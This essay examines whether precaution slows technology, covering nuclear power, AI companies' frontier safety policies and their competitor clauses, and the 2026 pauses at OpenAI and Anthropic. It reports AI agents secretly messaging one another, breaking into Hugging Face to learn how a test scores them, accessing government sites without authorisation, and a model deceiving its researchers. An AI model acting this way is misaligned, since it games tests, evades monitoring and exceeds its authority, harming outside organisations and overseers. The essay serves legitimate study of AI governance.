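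Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their figures don't fully support that. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of critics of regulation, so finding only 4 false alarms may show only that those critics chose bad examples. If we leave out the unsettled cases and compare the 4 false alarms with the roughly 29 real dangers, false alarms make up about one in eight. The definition of a false alarm also excludes products that companies abandoned voluntarily after a scare. An unbiased estimate would need a sample of all precautionary rules, including those nobody had complained about.

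Only two of the four false alarms, those about saccharin and food irradiation, held back a commercial product. In the swine flu campaign, officials instead hurried a medical product into use. After an outbreak among soldiers at one army base, the government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but officials feared they could not distribute it in time.

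### The cost of caution about nuclear power

AI Impacts considers nuclear power a case where caution did great harm. It estimates that safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the country tens of billions of dollars a year. Replacing coal would also reduce deaths from its smoke. The harm may have compounded over time. Technologies normally get cheaper as companies gain experience with them, and nuclear plants did until about 1970. Then rules and protests reduced the number of new plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

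Hansen and Tickner argue that the slowdown in US nuclear construction was not an example of excessive caution. The United States never formally banned new nuclear plants, and orders had fallen sharply before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By late 1975, electricity companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and the companies were cutting coal projects too. Hansen and Tickner add that radioactive waste remained a problem and that Chernobyl and Fukushima showed how serious an accident could be.

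The decline began before Three Mile Island, which is good evidence that the accident did not cause it. Safety rules may still have contributed, because they were one reason plants cost so much. But some of those rules may have prevented accidents, so the tenfold increase in cost can't all be counted as waste. The case against caution is strongest where a country gave up working reactors and burned more coal instead, because it had already paid to build the reactors and the harm from coal smoke was well known.

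Caution held back gene splicing much less than nuclear power, largely because the NIH could relax its rules as safe experiments accumulated. Caution about nuclear power limited the experience that might have justified looser rules. But nuclear plants did have serious accidents, so their opponents had better reasons to keep the restrictions than opponents of gene splicing did.

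## Have AI companies kept their promises to hold back dangerous models?

AI companies held models back before any of them had a written policy for doing so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had released their own copy, built with about $50,000 of computing. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little revenue, since it had no product to sell yet.

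Google had never promised to hold back its chatbots, but at first it did, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. It had a chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, by 2021, but kept both from general release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers responded by declaring a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready.

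### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's written promise about what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the usual four parts. For biological weapons they are:

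- **Capability threshold:** the model could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls this level "High".
- **Test:** OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way round the refusals. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.
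- **Safeguard:** OpenAI adds protections such as filters, monitoring and checks on who may use the model, and protects the model itself from theft.
- **Promise:** OpenAI will not deploy the model until these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A higher level, "Critical," covers models that could, for example, help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

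A company can keep promises like these and still become less careful. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, and words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" give them wide discretion. A company can also shorten its testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 policy followed reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4.

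A company can also shorten the list of dangers its policy covers. OpenAI's first policy covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own beliefs, but the 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI argued that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for wider solutions did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

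### What the companies may do if a rival goes ahead

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, in words quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out the measures needed at each level of capability to keep the risk acceptable. That requirement applied regardless of what other companies did.

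Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this promise. It has two lists, one of things Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

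- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every one of them can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when the models described earlier predict the most pressure to cut safety. In the coordination game's terms, Anthropic has promised to pace if it is sure that everyone else will.

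OpenAI's policy also has a competitor clause, but it works differently:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company may relax | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | It has no clear lead, and lacks strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |
| What it may do | Lower the safeguards it requires for that danger | Go ahead without meeting the industry-wide standard |
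| Conditions | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's | If rivals' risks are a major part of the argument for going ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve, and Anthropic must publish the comparison |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ in an important way when a company does not know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can show that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it can show that its rivals are careful or far behind. Labs keep much of their work private, so Anthropic will often be free to continue. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in July, still had an appendix on competitors.

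Google DeepMind is vaguer in its February 2025 policy, saying only that it may adopt the policy's measures or not depending on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a careless rival would raise the danger for everyone and make OpenAI's own safeguards less useful. Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the clause include Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is weaker than it looks, because small additions can accumulate. If the first unguarded model created a 4 percent chance of disaster and each later one added half a percentage point, every later company could call its own addition small, but eight of them would double the risk. The condition that OpenAI must stay stricter than its rival is more useful. Two companies that both kept to it could not lead each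 other to keep weakening their safeguards, although a third company with no policy could lead both to weaken theirs.

Anthropic describes its own change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

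The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. In Gan's model, where all labs are equally careful, a lab that slows down alone still reduces the risk. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen".

Critics objected to the broken promise as much as to the new policy. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark blames AI companies for the race because they resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law. He says Anthropic is the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

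*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, argues that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee admits that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise. One reader on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding "on more than a dozen occasions". Both can be right, because the text allowed for revision even if staff called it binding. People who joined or trusted the company because of what its staff told them still had reason to feel misled.

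Outside graders had a low opinion of these policies even before Anthropic's change. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the five other companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, so its choice of questions may favour strict answers. But SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates only how companies manage risk, also gave low scores in July 2025, with 35 percent for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI.

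### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of its safety team told Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the testers offered to work through the night and finish testing in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer because they would not do a good job that way.

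After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic released it on 24 February, a little later than planned. Amodei called the delay "painful". Two rivals released models around the same time, xAI with Grok 3 on 17 February and OpenAI with GPT-4.5 on the 27th. But the delay does not seem to have done Anthropic lasting harm. The investment round closed, and by April its annualized revenue had doubled in four months to $2 billion.

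The policy helped here because it specified what staff should look for and gave them a reason to interrupt a launch. It faced little pressure, since the company got the answer it wanted within a week.

In May, however, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the same threshold. It kept its promise by releasing the model with the stronger safeguards its policy required, including filters that check conversations for help with weapons. In Anthropic's earlier research, an experimental version of these filters had increased the computing needed to run a model by 24 percent. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the same standard's security requirements so that it no longer had to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

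### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back a much more valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model was still not on general sale when Anthropic first filed to sell shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

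Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up, and the amount may be smaller than it seems. Partners were to pay a high price once their free use ran out, and on 16 April Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. The company has since told investors that it underestimated how much computing it would need, so it might have struggled to serve a large, expensive model to all its customers anyway. The announcement also brought it a lot of attention.

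A week later, OpenAI partly copied the restriction by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to vetted defenders. But on 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to paying customers. The British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking tasks as Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had a head start of only about two weeks over people with access to a comparable model, although GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse would have made it harder to use for an attack.

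No written promise required Anthropic to restrict the model. Its February 2026 policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking, and Anthropic said when it announced the model that the policy had not required the restriction. Anthropic also made this decision itself, whereas the US government ordered the withdrawal of two Anthropic models that June under export-control law.

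The restriction fits the conditions under which waiting is the better choice in the models discussed earlier. Testers had found a specific danger, and other companies could easily verify the flaws and use the time to repair them. Anthropic also had a lead at the time, so it risked losing fewer customers by waiting.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company must publish a prospectus listing the main risks to investors before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes about 90 pages to these risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a warning that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an admission that the company's own safeguards "are incomplete". Disclosing risks protects a company from lawsuits by investors who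 say they weren't warned, so lawyers have a reason to include every risk they can think of. The list is therefore better evidence of the risks Anthropic thinks are possible than of how it would respond to them.

Anthropic says its success depends on having the best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's warning that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic has also made about $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of the contracts require a minimum payment regardless of demand. Delaying a model for safety reasons would reduce the company's income but not those minimum payments.

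The revenue at stake has grown too. In April 2025, Anthropic was taking in $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, a week's delay would have cost about $4 million then and would cost about $130 million now.

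The prospectus covers one decision that has already lost Anthropic business. In February 2026, within days of revising its safety policy, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. But Anthropic gained some consumers, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

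Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally protects directors who choose an expensive delay, but it does not require them to choose one, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and as ruling out slowing down unless other companies do too.

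Anthropic also acknowledges that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In that case, most of the loss would fall on people who never bought Anthropic's shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to the public and proposes a second prospectus for them.

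In November Anthropic said it had reached its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. The original policy called for a pause if Anthropic crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. The February 2026 version calls for more security work and outside review, and for a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful.

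### Which promises have held

Companies have mostly kept promises that required limited sacrifice. They have tested models before release, added filters when test results were worrying, and published reports, though sometimes late. Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as safety required, but it rewrote that promise before it had to decide whether to stop because of a model. OpenAI retained its promise to halt development at the Critical level in its 2025 policy, but wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level.

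The running example suggests why. The firm with a rival gains 25 by releasing a year early. Suppose that breaking a public promise would lose it trust worth 5 among customers and staff, and that its losses from delay grow evenly over the year. Leaving aside the danger itself, the firm would keep a promise that required a delay of up to about ten weeks and break one that required a year. If it expected the longer delay, it would do better to change the promise early, while it could still present the change as planning.

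Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is the main exception, because the company stood by it despite serious consequences of uncertain extent. The promise was specific, and anyone could see whether the company had kept it. By contrast, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had stopped training when its safety measures fell behind, because the company judges whether they have fallen behind.

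California has made these policies somewhat harder to ignore. Since January 2026, the state has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI has written a separate document to show how it complies. But a company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why it made the change. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy after consulting the trust, without the trust's consent.

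## Did the AI incidents of 2026 slow the leading companies?

In the second half of 2026, AI developers received the strongest kind of warning when their own models broke out of tests and entered other organisations' computers. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and held back some models, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

| Warning | Response | Length of delay | What resumed, and when |
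|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (disclosed 21 July) | OpenAI pauses part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Some research by 26 August; GPT-6 Astra released 3 September |
| Two incidents involving Anthropic's models (reported in late July) | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Training, apparently by early September |
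| OpenAI's agents exceed their instructions (disclosed in September) | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Until it has "additional safeguards" | OpenAI set a condition but no date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra falls short in safety tests (28 September) | OpenAI holds back a launch planned for October | About seven weeks at most | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, available by 18 November |
| No particular incident (announced 30 November) | Anthropic postpones training its next model | At least six weeks | Training planned for January 2027 |

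### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents (copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves) got onto the internet during training and began leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them offline and apart. In July, OpenAI gave agents a difficult hacking test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for a way to pass.

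Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, and some went ahead after recognising that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies, so its findings are good evidence of the danger but not of whether the response was adequate.

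In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairing the system. A security alert exposed the agents' activity on 19 July, about eight weeks after the team first noticed it. At Boeing, staff warnings also failed to reach or persuade the people who could act on them, but that failure lasted years.

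OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also says its existing monitoring system would have caught the agents more than a day before they entered Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

### What the summer pauses covered

In August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped "some aspects" of training after the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* explains that the halt covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and only for the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how its models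 behaved.

Other research continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The pause could still have been real, because a company that postpones one huge training run can use the computers for many small ones, so halting one stage of training would not necessarily slow research as a whole.

Anthropic had paused too, stopping the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Fortune (2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so neither had an obvious financial reason to interrupt its work.

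In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development at the "Critical" level. In August 2026 it said that its forthcoming Astra models might have reached that level in hacking. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI locked the models down and added precautions, but Sam Altman still meant to release them soon. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' promises to stop, and told them to keep those promises.

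OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the break-in. It kept its promise only if the new safeguards were sufficient, and under its policy OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they were.

### Warnings from the companies' own staff

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Fortune (2026) names Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The programmer Simon Willison gives the total as 1,324 employees. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, whose warning about competitive pressure covers countries as well as companies. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

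The petition asked for the means to slow down later, and some signatories wanted only a very mild slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". AI progress could therefore speed up considerably without any of them contradicting what they had signed.

People inside the companies also did not all agree. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the same day that the company's chief scientist signed.

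The warnings became sharper after Astra's release. Three days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, unwilling to contribute to what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but believed Anthropic was trying its best. That same day OpenAI revealed it already had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra.

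A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet. He urged every developer to act as if the incident, which had involved a rival of Anthropic, had happened to them. But the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to admit outside evaluators, which did not require it to delay anything.

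### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in the week of 21 September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company had just disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. The pause did not stop sales or launches. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) reports that the company released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week.

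On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had found that the model tried to deceive them and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a test result stopping a commercial launch. The product had a name and a planned launch month, the fault was specific, and close rivals were selling comparable models. It resembles Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, except that this time the tests revealed a problem.

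Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while NPR describes it as delayed. The difference mattered little to customers, because by 18 November they had GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked that day above Google's newest model. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

### Did Anthropic delay training or release?

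On 30 November, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model. But Amodei's essay says that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (passage quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, so the delay applied to a model that did not yet exist.

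The confusion is understandable because the essay also describes two delays besides the six-week one. Anthropic had recently postponed some launches until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and it had limited its employees' use of a new model while it tested and strengthened its controls.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026,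 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But in September he had cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the whole industry to slow down, so the break-in probably contributed indirectly.

The delay could cost Anthropic about $780 million in sales. This estimate assumes that the delay holds up a model by six weeks, that the model would raise sales by a tenth, and that revenue otherwise stays at its third-quarter level. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

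### What did not slow down

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, by Artificial Analysis's count. Chinese companies also kept releasing models. The Next Web reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November.

OpenAI's releases show little sign of slowing. The company released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, then GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, an average of nine and a half weeks between releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within eleven weeks, even though OpenAI had abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 in the meantime. These are too few releases to establish a trend, and version numbers do not mark equal amounts of progress.

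In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from the help of AI. At double speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks, work for six, and still make as much progress as it had in twelve weeks a year before. Anthropic stopped much less than that, postponing one stage of training for one model.

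Release dates also lag behind any slowdown in training. A model released in October may have finished most of its training before the July incident. If the summer pauses slowed development, the effect might not appear in products until 2027.

### Were the delays large enough to matter?

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when tests fell short. Barez also wanted independent oversight, because OpenAI had made the decision through its own voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

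In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much the same delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day rule has a larger effect in the group's model. If Anthropic kept it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four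 weeks later.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A product may reach customers six weeks late while the research that leads to later models hardly slows. Anthropic would then lose sales but still make nearly as much progress towards AI that improves itself, and that progress is what most worries the people who want a slowdown.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a rougher estimate of the delay from the waiting rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and that all progress ceases during each 14-day wait. The rule would then delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. He also objects that Amodei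 wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt one until competitors do.

Häggström thinks a company should stop even if it must do so alone. In August the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that stopping alone was already the rational choice, because the danger was high and other labs could follow more easily if one stopped. Mowshowitz did not agree then, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Gan's result for a lab that slows alone gives Irving's argument some support.

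Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also adds to the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, does not think the example justifies adding to the race, because he considers even the practices Anthropic wants its rivals to copy woefully inadequate.

### Marketing, or a gift to China?

Some observers doubt that the companies changed much. "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," said Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, who nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's decision. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

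OpenAI probably did not hold back GPT-6.1 for publicity. It gave up a planned launch, and a company gains little by announcing that its product deceived its researchers. But OpenAI made the announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had an extra reason to appear responsible.

Anthropic's delay is harder to judge from outside. One reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if so, someone inside the company would probably expose it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could answer the question if they can see the original schedule and are free to publish it.

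The opposite complaint is that even a short pause would help China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei also wants the US to stay ahead, and partly for that reason he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size.

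If Lifland's estimate of two to three days is right, however, the loss is close to nothing. The delay cannot be both too small to reduce the danger and large enough to give China the lead, unless the lead depends on the next product rather than the research behind it. Part of the purpose was also to protect the model's weights, and a thief who obtained them would gain far more than six weeks.

### What would have happened otherwise?

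A company can move more slowly than it otherwise would have and still move faster than it did before. If AI assistance would have tripled a developer's speed over a year, but safety measures limited the increase to a doubling, an outsider who sees only the doubling cannot tell whether the measures slowed the developer at all.

Whether the companies slowed therefore depends on the baseline. In August Samuel Hammond, who supports the petition's aims, extended the trend in release dates and projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that companies would release models that often. In the autumn the whole industry released models far less often than that projection implied, but almost as often as it had the previous spring.

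The cause of each delay is also uncertain. The break-in almost certainly caused OpenAI's first pause, which came soon after it and directly addressed its causes. By late September the company also faced pressure from the White House and its own staff. GPT-6.2 might have been a repaired GPT-6.1 or a model that OpenAI was already building. If OpenAI was already building it, the company may have skipped one product without slowing the next.

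Google cannot serve as the missing comparison, although it kept releasing models while its rivals paused. It had received a warning too, since Johnson lists it among the companies whose models escaped internal test environments that summer. It may also have sped up its releases because OpenAI had stopped. If so, comparing the two companies would overstate how much the warning slowed OpenAI, and the industry as a whole would have slowed even less.

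## Do businesses that buy AI slow down when they are warned?

Businesses could slow AI down by using less of it, even if developers did not slow down, but more businesses used it in 2026. In the US Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of businesses with employees said they had used AI, up from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the series.

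The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups, and questions a different group every two weeks. In the winter of 2025–26 the Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI, and about one business in ten replied (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). That winter 18 percent of firms used AI, and they employed 32 percent of workers.

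Large firms use AI most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a November 2025 survey of executives in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of workers. Allen thinks the gap between 18 and 78 percent exists mainly because the executives' survey gives more weight to large firms. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, which explains about a quarter of the gap. The rest probably comes mainly from differences in who answers and what they count as using AI.

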